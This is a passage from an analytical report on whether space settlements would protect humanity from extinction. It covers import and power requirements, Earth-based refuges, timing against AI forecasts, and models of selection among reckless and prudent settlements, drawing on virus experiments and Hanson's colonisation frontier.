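Importing everything would also be slow. At 20 tonnes per landing, the equipment and initial supplies would need at least 1,529 successful deliveries. Earth and Mars line up about every 26 months, so with 100 deliveries per alignment, the first and last groups would be more than 32 years apart. If the settlers made 90 per cent of the equipment on Mars, 179 deliveries would be enough, but they would have to produce 27,000 tonnes of working hardware there.

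In the 1,000-resident case, making replacement equipment locally raises average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. The higher figure could be anywhere from 17 to 26 megawatts, depending on how long the equipment lasts. Supplying 19.5 megawatts would take about 195 nuclear plants of 100 kilowatts each, and engineers have yet to qualify even one plant of that size for the Moon.

A settlement can make all of a product and still depend on Earth for it. Turyshev describes a plant that makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year. Over ten years, including a three-year start-up period, it cuts total deliveries from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419. At full output, the settlement no longer imports the finished equipment, but the plant still needs 16.1 tonnes of imported ingredients and support a year. If those are electronics or catalysts that nobody on Mars can make, production stops soon after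 they run out.

Knowledge is much easier to move than equipment. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, calculate that a laser link at a speed NASA has already demonstrated could send more than a million billion bytes a year to the Moon, enough to keep a library of books and scientific papers up to date. But they acknowledge that the library's usefulness for rebuilding civilisation would depend on how self-sufficient the settlers were.

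The tonnages and power figures are calculated from chosen inputs, because nobody has built such a settlement. By these calculations, a settlement could have enough food and air and still die out slowly as its machines wore out. Better factories might solve that problem, but it would still be unknown whether people can have healthy children away from Earth.

Nobody knows whether human pregnancy, childhood development and later fertility would be normal in the gravity of Mars (38 per cent of Earth's) or the Moon (about 17 per cent), and radiation adds to the uncertainty. In experiments on mice, the lowest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle function was 67 per cent of Earth's, but Turyshev warns against treating this as a threshold for humans. Settlers could instead live in a rotating habitat, which would need a radius of 224 metres to imitate Earth's gravity at two turns a minute.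 Nobody has yet tested a permanent one with people inside.

These questions take a long time to answer, because a child born on Mars would have to grow up and have children before anyone knew that people could complete the whole life cycle there. Sending many founders or a bank of frozen embryos would not remove the need for that evidence. Turyshev thinks recoverable habitats, small resource plants and experiments with controlled gravity are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, given steady funding. Broad industrial renewal would take several decades more. He gives no date for a population that could continue independently of Earth, because he thinks nobody can yet set one.

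### Would a refuge on Earth do the same job?

A refuge on Earth already has air, normal gravity and accessible water. It needs far less transport, and people already know that children can grow up there. The Practical Ethics post acknowledges that such a refuge would cost little compared with settling Mars, though its effectiveness is disputed. It presents isolation as the main advantage of Mars.

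A reader of the post objected that nothing, not even a full nuclear war, could make Earth as hostile to life as Mars already is. The author replied that people who learned to build closed, climate-controlled habitats for Mars could also build them on Earth as excellent refuges. That is a good reason to develop the technology, but also a reason to build the first habitats on Earth.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, considered underground and space refuges together. Besides isolation and self-sufficiency, they wanted a refuge to be independent of the surface, so that its people could get food and deal with waste whatever happened outside. Such a refuge underground could outlast a nuclear winter or the aftermath of an asteroid impact. Its residents could walk out when the sky cleared, whereas settlers on Mars would need working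 ships to resettle Earth.

No single place on Earth is well protected against every disaster. Jehn and colleagues found that Australia had the widest range of strengths, but that even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation. Islands are easy to isolate but often lack industry. Communities that use little modern technology might barely notice the loss of the power grid but would have the most trouble rebuilding it. Still, a government could probably prepare many different refuges for the price of a city on Mars.

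Turyshev judges a space settlement by how much more it would protect people than the best alternative on Earth. Suppose the settlement would survive 90 per cent of disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, that spending on prevention and refuges would avert half of those disasters, and that the settlement's extra cost equalled a thousandth of the value people put on avoiding the loss. The settlement would then be the better choice only if the chance of such a disaster were above 0.25 per cent, or above 1 per cent if it would survive only 60 per cent of them. If it protected people no better than the cheaper alternative, it would never be worth the extra cost for safety alone.

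Those percentages are illustrative, and the answer would differ between hazards. A refuge on Earth could provide most of the protection that a Mars settlement could against a loss of sunlight. Against an engineered pandemic, a six-month journey through space is a better barrier than the locked door of a refuge on Earth, because the people inside the refuge might open it too early.

### Could an independent settlement exist in time?

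A settlement protects nobody from a disaster that happens before it is ready. Turyshev expresses its benefit as

Δ*p* = ∫ *f*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) describes how likely the disaster is to happen at each date, and *q*(*t*) is the chance that the settlement would survive it if it happened then. Suppose the chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next century is 1 per cent, spread evenly in time. If a settlement with a 90 per cent chance of survival already existed, it would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.90 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become independent, it would do nothing about the first 30 years' risk, and the reduction would be only 0.63 points. With a wait of 70 years, it would be about 0.27.

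Longer waits are plausible. The philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites a study estimating that it would take at least a century to build a Mars colony able to feed a million people. A settlement whose capacity grew by 5 per cent a year, after replacing worn-out equipment, would take 46 years to grow tenfold and about 138 years to grow from 1,000 people to the million that Musk wants. At 10 per cent a year, reaching a million would take 69 years. Shipments of people and machines from Earth could speed this up, as long as Earth could still send them.

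Most forecasts put very capable AI sooner than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming that it arrives before 2100. These are different milestones, and OpenAI's date is a company's goal for its own work. Even the 2050 date is only 24 years away. Musk's estimates of under ten years for a self-growing city on the Moon and over twenty for one on Mars might just meet it, but Turyshev's assessment gives little reason to expect an independent population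 by then.

AI might also speed up settlement by designing better machines and running factories with few people, but it would hardly shorten some delays. In one of Turyshev's examples, faster diagnosis of a fault cuts a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the spare part takes 30 days to arrive, the same improvement cuts the repair only from 738 hours to 731. Children would still take as long to grow up. If the most dangerous period of AI development comes in the next few decades, humanity will probably go through it without an independent settlement elsewhere.

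The philosopher David Thorstad makes timing part of a wider argument about the value of reducing extinction risk. If that risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more full centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. To get an enormous gain, one has to assume that humanity is in a short period of high risk and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. People often suggest that space settlement will end the dangerous period.

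Thorstad doubts that settlement would come soon enough or reduce the risk enough. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would have about a 51 per cent chance of surviving three centuries and about a 1 per cent chance of surviving twenty. He also doubts that settling Mars could make the largest human-made risks a thousand or ten thousand times smaller, since people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars. This objection is weaker for laboratory accidents, where distance would help a great deal, and for settlements much farther away than Mars.

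One reply to the argument about timing is that a late settlement could still be very valuable if humanity survived the wait. Suppose settlement took three centuries and then cut the risk to one in 10,000 per century. The expected future would be about 5,100 centuries, even after allowing for the roughly even chance that humanity would not survive that long. If settlement took twenty centuries, the expected future would fall to about 120 centuries, which is still much more than the four expected without settlement.

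But the reply holds only if settlement makes the later risk very small. If dangers shared by every settlement kept that risk at 1 per cent per century, the expected future after a three-century wait would be about 50 centuries instead of 5,100. Until an independent settlement exists, humanity can improve its chances only by preventing disasters on Earth or preparing to survive them there.

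## Would local disasters leave the prudent in the majority?

In a hypothetical group of 150 independent settlements, 100 allow research on dangerous viruses and 50 ban it. Children keep the policy they grew up with, and so do people who leave to found a new settlement. Every few centuries, a laboratory accident kills everyone in one of the settlements that allow the research. People from another settlement eventually move in, and if they come from one with a ban, they bring the ban with them. After enough accidents, every settlement has the ban, although nobody has changed their mind.

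This is natural selection applied to policies. Even if every step works, reckless settlements disappear only through their own disasters, and everyone else has to survive all of those disasters.

### How many disasters would everyone have to survive?

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. It is an illustration made for this report and does not come from the literature. There are *R* reckless settlements, and each eventually has one disaster. The disaster always destroys the settlement where it starts, and it destroys everyone with probability *s*, the spillover chance. Prudent settlements have no disasters, and their people refill the empty places. The civilisation survives one disaster with probability 1 − *s* and two with probability (1 − *s*)². The chance that it still exists when the last reckless settlement has gone is

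(1 − *s*)^*R*

| Reckless settlements | *s* = 0.1% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

If the spillover chance is 1 per cent per disaster, a civilisation that has a hundred disasters is more likely to die than to survive. Its chance of survival depends roughly on *R* multiplied by *s*, so a civilisation with ten times as many reckless settlements needs a spillover chance ten times lower to be equally safe.

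The formula does not depend on how often disasters happen. If the reckless settlements made their laboratories ten times safer, the hundred accidents would take ten times as long to happen, but the chance of surviving them all would be the same. The extra time could still help, because some settlements might give up the research in the meantime. If half of them did so before their accident, there would be only 50 disasters to survive, and with *s* at 1 per cent the chance would rise from 37 to about 60 per cent. Persuading settlements to stop would also save the people living in them, who would die if prudence spread only by selection.

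The calculation so far assumes that reckless settlements found no others. If each instead founds on average half a reckless successor before its disaster, the first hundred lead to 50 more, those to 25, and so on, for a total of about 200 disasters. With *s* at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving them all falls from 37 to about 13 per cent. If each leaves 0.9 successors on average, there are about 1,000 disasters and the chance is about one in 23,000. If each leaves exactly one, the number of reckless settlements never falls, and if each leaves more than one, it tends to grow. Disasters can then continue without end. If they do, and *s* stays above some fixed level, one of them will eventually reach everybody. A reckless settlement that grows faster than its cautious neighbours might well leave that many successors.

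Reckless settlements can also resettle the sites of other reckless settlements that were destroyed. After the first disaster in the example, 99 reckless settlements and 50 prudent ones remain. If the new settlers always come from a randomly chosen survivor, they have only about a one-in-three chance of bringing the ban this first time. Removing the last reckless settlement then takes about 165 disasters on average, and the chance of surviving them all is about 19 per cent. Prudent settlements could improve these odds by keeping ships ready and reaching the empty sites first.

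Becoming the majority is much easier. If prudent settlers refill every empty place, they hold 76 of the 150 settlements after 26 disasters, and with *s* at 1 per cent there is a 77 per cent chance that humanity survives that long. But 74 reckless settlements would remain, and the chance of surviving their disasters would be only 48 per cent. A prudent majority could help by persuading or forcing the others to stop, but having a majority does not by itself contain the next accident.

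### An experiment with viruses

Biologists have tested part of the selection argument on viruses, some of which use up their hosts so fast that they run out of them. In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *E. coli* with T4, a virus that infects it, in a large network of wells on laboratory plates. Each well held a small separate population. A robot moved samples only between nearby wells in some networks and between any wells in others.

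Two kinds of virus evolved, which the researchers called rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when they shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive alone. The pattern of migration was enough to determine which kind came to dominate. Prudent viruses did when migration was local, and rapacious ones did when it was unrestricted.

The likely reason is that a fast-killing virus soon runs out of victims nearby. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments on how harmful diseases become, describes how such a virus ends up surrounded by hosts that are already infected and may die out locally if it cannot travel far. A virus that can travel anywhere can move on from the area it has depleted. The review reports that theorists broadly agree that selection favours milder diseases when movement is restricted than when places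 are well connected.

In a follow-up study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman and colleagues (2010) found that mutations at a single place in T4's genome made the virus more harmful and were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive. Restraint in these viruses therefore passed reliably from parent to offspring, whereas a law is much less certain to be inherited.

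The experiment is good evidence that separation can favour restraint, but it did not test spillover, because a collapse in one well could not destroy every other well at once. It also measured only one kind of restraint. Bashey (2007) points out that in the work of Kerr and colleagues, and in a similar experiment by Boots and Mealor, the parasites infected fewer hosts but harmed each one no less. Similarly, a settlement might build fewer dangerous laboratories but run them no more carefully.

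A virus can itself benefit from being less infectious. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes viruses kept on agar plates for 550 generations. A single mutation made them slower to attach to bacteria, and they produced larger patches of dead bacteria with more viruses per unit area. A computer model suggested that less sticky viruses did better because they drifted further before attaching. A prudent settlement might benefit similarly if its caution left it with more people and ships to found others.

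Other results point the opposite way. Leggett, Wild and colleagues, in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, note that a virus can also spread less because it uses up its host quickly, so selection for low transmission need not make the virus gentler on its host. They tested this in 24 networks of 12 wells each, over about 20 generations of the virus. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, a mathematical study, concludes that differences between places always favour more harmful and infectious diseases. It considers differences in how much hosts move, how fast they reproduce, how many an area can support and how quickly they lose immunity. Real settlements would differ at least as much as these populations, with some large and busy and others small and remote.

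In the model in *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations*, the disease becomes more harmful as migration becomes easier for its hosts. If the same holds for settlements, better ships would help prudent communities refill empty places, but they would also let reckless communities found successors before their own disasters struck.

### How long would selection take?

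Human groups do not pass on their customs through genes, so a better comparison might be a place where groups often disappear. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) gathered anthropologists' records of group extinctions in New Guinea. The Mae Enga, a highland people, were their best-known case, losing 18 per cent of their clans in a 25-year generation. Across the groups with usable records, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

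From these rates they estimated that a single custom that helps a group survive would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this route alone. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose groups with the custom never die out, groups without it disappear at the median rate, and survivors refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, each generation. For the custom to go from 10 to 90 per cent of groups, that ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. At the highest recorded rate it takes about 300 years, and at the lowest about 6,800.

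Those times are short by the standards of space settlement, but they are based on the New Guinea rates, which are very high. At the median rate, about half of the groups without the custom would be destroyed in a century. If reckless settlements had a 1 per cent chance of destroying themselves per century, prudence would take about 44,000 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of settlements. Slow selection would not by itself make the model's spillovers more likely, but it would leave much more time for policies to change and other disasters to strike.

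The clans also differ from settlements in how they ended. Turchin explains in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a clan typically disappeared after losing a war with a neighbour, and most of its members moved in with relatives in other clans. The clans that vanished were therefore weak in war, which is a different fault from carelessness with technology. Their members could also carry their old customs to their new homes. Similarly, if most people escaped a slow disaster in a space settlement, its virologists might take their skills, and their belief that the accident was bad luck, to a neighbouring one.

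Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, adds that the loss of clans changed the region's cultures very little. Clans mostly fought others in their own language group, so winners and losers presumably had similar customs. Whole language groups disappeared very slowly, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin attributes this to mountains and dense forest, which made it hard for one group to spread. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, single groups repeatedly replaced others across thousands of kilometres.

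Space settlements might face the same trade-off. Great distances would help communities keep different policies, but they would also make it harder for one community to replace another.

### Would prudent settlements stay prudent?

Suppose a settlement that allows virus research develops a vaccine that its neighbours need, and becomes rich. People elsewhere notice the wealth long before they see an accident, and some settlements repeal their own bans on the research. Imitation then reduces the number of prudent settlements before selection has removed any settlement at all.

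People who copy a successful neighbour may also miss what made it safe. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) note that less successful groups usually adopt only some of another group's traits, and that selection between groups might not explain why they take one trait and leave another. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine parts of different faiths. A settlement might likewise copy a neighbour's laboratories but not its inspections, and end up more reckless than that neighbour.

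*Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) drew on fieldwork in two regions with many ethnic groups. It did not find support for the idea that a whole culture spreads or dies as a unit, or for the prediction that selection should make cultures more alike. It is a short commentary on only two regions, so it does not settle the matter. But if customs spread separately, a settlement founded by prudent people could inherit their language and religion without their ban on virus research.

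A settlement's ban can also fail because its own members break it. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) describe how a group does better if its members use shared resources slowly, but any member who uses them fast does better than the rest. Ronn, in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that forms colonies to share resources when starving. Over time, bacteria that take without contributing spread through a colony until it dies out. A company that secretly broke its settlement's ban might similarly take all the profit while everyone shared the danger, so the settlement would have to keep checking for violations.

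Policies can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as an election or a forgotten history lesson. To include this, suppose each prudent settlement drops its ban with probability *u* per century, and each reckless one destroys itself with probability *d*. Survivors refill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If *x* is the share of settlements that are reckless, repeals add *u*(1 − *x*) to that share each century and disasters followed by prudent resettlement remove about *dx*(1 − *x*). The two balance when

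*x* = *u*/*d*

With *u* at 1 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, the reckless share never falls below about 10 per cent for long. A civilisation of 100 settlements would have about ten reckless ones and one disaster per century. If *s* were 1 per cent, each century would carry a 1 per cent risk of losing everyone, and the dangerous period would never end. Deadlier technology would not lower this risk, because if reckless settlements destroyed themselves twice as fast, there would be only five at a time but still about one disaster per century.

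A 1 per cent chance of repeal per century is also optimistic, because it means a ban lasts 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as people have had writing. If bans lasted 1,000 years on average, *u* would equal *d* and selection could not preserve any prudent settlements, unless some reckless ones also adopted bans. Such reforms would reduce the number of disasters, but the safety would come partly from learning.

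### When selection favours the wrong settlements

Prudence about one technology may leave a settlement more exposed to other dangers. Suppose a community that avoids virus research has an 8 per cent chance per century of dying in a natural plague. A more reckless community does the research, and its better vaccines cut that risk to 2 per cent, but it has a 4 per cent chance of killing itself in a laboratory accident. Its total risk is about 6 per cent, so selection would favour it even though it runs the only laboratory whose accidents might reach everyone.

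A disaster that spreads beyond the settlement where it began kills the prudent along with the reckless, so it does not favour prudence. If a technology's accidents almost always reach everyone, selection can hardly favour prudence at all, and the first serious accident will probably kill everyone. Selection therefore works best against the hazards that least threaten the wider civilisation.

Chance matters as well, particularly when there are few settlements. Suppose half of a group of settlements are prudent and half reckless, and all disasters are local. Whenever one dies, a randomly chosen survivor refills its place and keeps its own policy there. Prudent settlements sometimes die too, perhaps from an asteroid or a failed harvest. Eventually, one policy holds everywhere. If reckless settlements die *k* times as often as prudent ones and there are *N* settlements, the chance that the reckless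 policy wins is

1/(1 + *k*^(*N*/2))

| Settlements | Reckless die twice as often | Reckless die 10% more often |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.8% |

With four settlements, the reckless policy wins one time in five even though it doubles the danger. With ten settlements, the prudent policy wins only slightly more than half the time if the difference in danger is small. If only one of ten settlements starts out prudent, it has only about an even chance of eventually replacing the others, even if they die out twice as often, because it might be the next to die out.

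Selection therefore works reliably only with many settlements, but more reckless settlements also mean more disasters to survive. If half of 100 settlements are reckless, at least 50 disasters must stay local before selection alone has removed them. If *s* is 1 per cent, the chance of that is at most about 60 per cent. A civilisation with four settlements, two of them reckless, has a 98 per cent chance of surviving two such disasters, but which policy remains might be a matter of luck.

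### What could the survivors conclude?

It is risky for people in a long-lived settlement to assume that their policies kept them safe, because they may only have been lucky. Ronn, who has written a book on how competition can reward destructive behaviour, describes a thought experiment that shows why. There are ten billion sealed rooms of living things. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with what he calls a "kamikaze gene", which makes its carriers consume everything around them until nothing can live there. After 126 generations, only one room still contains life. This figure is right if about a sixth of the remaining rooms die in each generation. Life would look stable to the inhabitants of the last room, but they would be as likely as anyone before them to die out in the next generation.

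Selection failed to make the rooms safer because the survivors had nothing protective to pass on. Surviving settlements might, if their policies helped them survive. Survival is stronger evidence of prudence when recklessness is more dangerous. Suppose half of all settlements are reckless at the start and prudent ones have no disasters. If a reckless settlement has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed each century, then a settlement that still exists after three centuries is about 89 per cent likely to be prudent. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, that likelihood is about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at the start.

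Ronn uses the rooms to argue that life on Earth may have been lucky and may be more fragile than its long history suggests. In a reply to a reader, he said one of the strongest objections is that a destructive mutation can't easily kill all life if life is diverse enough. The equivalent for settlements is a low chance of spillover, so the disagreement is about how large *s* is.

A record of past disasters would be a poor guide to that number. If an outside observer watched thirty local disasters in a row, that would be strong evidence that *s* is below about 10 per cent, but showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300. People inside the civilisation have an additional problem. They would not have survived a global catastrophe, so their record would contain none whether *s* is low or high. Accidents that destroyed two or three settlements before stopping would be more informative,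 since the remaining settlements could study how the harm had travelled.

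## Does settling space reward caution or speed?

When the number of sites is fixed, a policy can spread only when a settlement dies and someone refills its site. But space has a great deal of empty territory, so policies can also spread through new settlements. A reckless settlement that founds five others before it destroys itself leaves more settlements behind than a cautious one that founds two and survives. Whether settling space favours caution may therefore depend on how much room is left.

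Most of the arguments come from people trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations even though the galaxy seems old enough for one to have spread across it.

### The argument that restraint wins

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth, and that this acts as a kind of natural selection. In a passage that the economist Hanson (1998) quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Papagiannis wrote that civilisations that gave up material growth for other goals would be "the only ones to survive this crisis". He explained his reasoning more clearly in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (Papagiannis, 1988). He thought it unrealistic to carry resources from star to star, so a civilisation could last for millions of years only if its use of matter and energy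 hardly grew. The arithmetic supports him, since consumption that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in 1,000 years and over 400 million times larger in 2,000.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made a similar argument about weapons in 1983, which Hanson also quotes. They argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after developing apocalyptic weapons. Those that lived long enough to settle much of the galaxy would be "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". This resembles the selection claim, but the selection is among whole civilisations rather than neighbouring settlements. Sagan and Newman also thought that practically every state and every individual in a surviving civilisation would have to have peaceful habits.

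Two later papers develop the argument about limits. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that civilisations that expand quickly may collapse, while slower ones have not yet filled the galaxy. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) starts from the finding that the energy use of cities grows faster than their population. It argues that such growth leads to crises that a society can only postpone, through resets or innovations that it needs more and more often.

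*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that such arguments treat a civilisation spread over many stars as a single unit. If each colony collapses after a few thousand years but founds two others first, its way of life still spreads, because the number of colonies keeps growing until the empty sites run out. Limits would prevent this only if hardly any colony managed to launch a ship before collapsing, or if the sustainable ones never wanted to launch one.

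Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated how the outcome might depend on travel speed. Treating civilisations as analogous to parasites and planets to their hosts, they scored each civilisation from −1 to +1 for the damage it did to its home planet. They assumed that more damaging civilisations were more likely to destroy themselves before leaving home. When civilisations could spread only within their own planetary system, the least damaging were about five times as common as the most damaging. When ships could travel between stars, the damaging civilisations did better as the ships' top speed rose, until they dominated.

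Both results depend heavily on the simulation's design. Damaging civilisations faced self-destruction from the start. Only they could send ships to other stars, and the most damaging could fly fastest. Colonies could not found further colonies, and no civilisation settled a lifeless planet. The simulation is therefore a useful illustration of how speed could matter but weak evidence that it would.

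### Hanson's oases and seeds

Hanson thought that astronomers were relying on intuition about how societies behave, and built an economic model instead. In the model, space is a desert dotted with oases, such as stars, that hold the useful resources. A colony at one oasis launches seeds towards others, but most die on the way. A seed is anything that can start a new colony, and in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) Hanson imagines sizes from a grain of pollen to a battleship.

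If a colony grows for *s* years before launching seeds that travel a distance *x* at speed *v*, the time between generations is roughly

*T* = *s* + *x*/*v*

and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Suppose seeds fly ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years. Colonies that launch after 200 years advance ten light years every 300 years. Colonies that spend another century on safety tests need 400 years for the same distance. When the faster lineage has gone 1,000 light years, the cautious one has gone 750, so everyone at the frontier descends from the faster lineage. It makes no difference to the frontier if every colony in that lineage blew itself up the year after its seeds left.

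A lineage also has to replace itself. If a colony launches *N* seeds and *A* launches are needed for one to arrive safely, the average number of successors is

*G* = *N*/*A*

Hanson's first result is that *G* falls to exactly one at the frontier. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so it has two successors. A rival that launches earlier, with only 500 seeds, has one successor but pulls ahead. Colonists can trade any spare successors for speed, and after enough generations only those who made the trade remain at the frontier. They come to value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

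They are still careful about some things. They generally wait to launch until their colony's growth starts to slow, because until then the extra resources are worth more than the lost time. They also value tough seeds very highly. If the danger per light year is constant and only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger lets one in a million survive, and halving it again lets one in a thousand survive. Frontier colonists would therefore work hard to prevent accidents in flight but neglect what happens to an oasis after the seeds leave.

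Hanson adds that they would tolerate local risks more readily than risks that strike a whole region at once, because local risks average out over a wide frontier. They could easily accept the risk of a laboratory accident that always stayed in one settlement.

All of this follows from assumptions, some of them strong. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonies differ in their preferences, pass them on to their successors and compete for many generations without coordinating. By then technology has stopped improving, and nearly everyone has the same level of it. Developing several neighbouring oases together brings little advantage, so a rich settled region cannot outproduce the frontier that way.

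Hanson also assumes that an occupied oasis is easy to defend. In 1998 he assumed that the first arrival would keep it, and ignored differences in how hard oases are to defend. In 2008 he assumed that even a moderately developed colony could repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though attackers might have enough resources to destroy an oasis from a distance. *Against the Empire* (2008), which argues that nobody should take interstellar expansion for granted, gives this some support by pointing out that conquest would take far more resources than settling empty sites. But if invasion took few resources, later arrivals could take the best sites from the front-runners, and speed would be less of an advantage.

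Hanson claimed only that the whole package had at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

### What happens behind the frontier?

Delays and accidents cause most colonists to fall behind the frontier. In Hanson's 1998 model, they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they give up on slow-growing sites and chase the frontier, even though each generation on average falls further back. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. A region the colonization wave had passed would contain few people and a lot of unused material.

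Hanson's 2008 account is less bleak. If a small share of the colonists stay put, they can develop their oasis and later resettle empty ones nearby. Competition at the frontier works only weakly against leaving them behind, because losing so few people is a slight disadvantage. Since the first people at an oasis can repel invaders, the character of the region depends for a long time on who happened to stay. Hanson says local selection might eventually favour some of these communities over others, but he does not pursue the idea.

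Self-destruction is one way this could happen. A settlement that can repel every invader can still destroy itself, leaving its site free for a neighbour, so easy defence does not protect a settlement with a reckless policy from the disasters that policy causes.

Cautious settlers might also arrive later. Hanson notes that a slower wave could follow the first and use the oases that grow too slowly to interest the first wave. If the slower wave started from the same place but moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would at any time have reached less than half the volume that the first wave had. The cautious lineage in the earlier example, at 75 per cent of the speed, would have reached about 42 per cent.

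### When do the two pressures conflict?

A calculation made for this report shows how the advantage can shift between reckless and prudent settlements. Suppose that while every site is free, a reckless settlement founds four others per thousand years and a prudent one founds two. Reckless settlements destroy themselves at a rate of one per thousand years, and prudent ones at a tenth of that rate. Each settlement inherits its parent's policy, all disasters are local, and a ship that reaches an occupied site founds nothing. If a share *f* of the sites is free, the founding rates fall to 4*f* and 2*f*, so the growth rates per settlement are 4*f* − 1 for the reckless and 2*f* − 0.1 for the prudent.

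| Share of sites free | Reckless growth per thousand years | Prudent growth per thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5% | −0.8 | 0 |

Reckless settlements multiply faster than prudent ones until 55 per cent of the sites are full, after which prudent ones multiply faster. Once three-quarters of the sites are full, reckless settlements can only replace their losses, while prudent ones keep multiplying until too few sites are free for reckless ones to survive.

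The policy with the larger difference between founding and death rates wins at the frontier, while the one with the larger ratio of founding to death rates wins in the crowded interior. With the other numbers unchanged, recklessness wins at the frontier and prudence in the interior only if a reckless settlement founds between 2.9 and 20 others per thousand years. Below 2.9, prudence wins in both places, because reckless settlements die too soon to exploit the open territory. Above 20, recklessness wins in both, because reckless settlements refill empty sites fast enough to make up for their short lives.

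Viruses follow the same pattern. According to the review *Causes and Consequences of Spatial Within-Host Viral Spread*, selection favors fast growth at the edge of an expanding population, where resources are plentiful, and efficient resource use in the interior, where they are scarce. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* similarly describes harmful strains that lead an epidemic's advance and are then replaced by more prudent ones.

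Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested the change over time directly. They put two forms of a virus in cultures of *E. coli*, one that can lie dormant in its host and a mutant that is much more harmful. The mutant had a strong advantage early in the epidemic and lost it as more of the bacteria became infected. The experiment had no moving frontier, so it is stronger evidence for the effect of running out of uninfected hosts than for the effect of location.

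In space, the interior eventually becomes much larger than the frontier. If a wave of settlement spreads evenly in all directions and its outer 100 light years count as frontier, the frontier holds about 27 per cent of the volume when the radius is 1,000 light years and 3 per cent when it is 10,000. Within one solar system, good sites might run out much sooner. The interior pressure would then affect most settlements, although the frontier would still determine who got there first.

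That head start could be deadly. Suppose reckless settlements spread across 1,000 sites until their number levels off at about 750, and a single prudent settlement then starts to spread among them. At the rates above, prudent settlements would typically need about 16,000 years to become the majority, and the reckless ones would have nearly 11,000 disasters in that time. Even if only one disaster in 10,000 reached everybody, the chance of surviving them all would be about one in three. If prudent settlements held 100 of the sites from the start, they would need about 4,000 years, and the chance of survival would be about 80 per cent. Slow settlers could therefore make everyone much safer if they keep up well enough to claim some of the territory early.

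### Selection within a civilisation and between civilisations

Papagiannis, Sagan and Newman mostly compared civilisations with one another, while Hanson compared colonists within one expanding civilisation. Jim Buhler makes this distinction explicit in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post about which values space settlement would favour. Groups whose values suit survival and expansion come to control more of the resources within their civilisation, and the civilisations with the most expansionist values get more territory than others.

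Both older arguments could then be right about different periods. Civilisations that cannot restrain themselves might die on their home planets, so that only peaceful ones leave. Once a peaceful civilisation had founded thousands of settlements, some might abandon that restraint and expand quickly. If each new settlement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one had would be 63 per cent after 1,000 settlements and over 99 per cent after 5,000. Sagan and Newman's condition about every state and every individual matters so much because Hanson's argument needs only a few exceptions.

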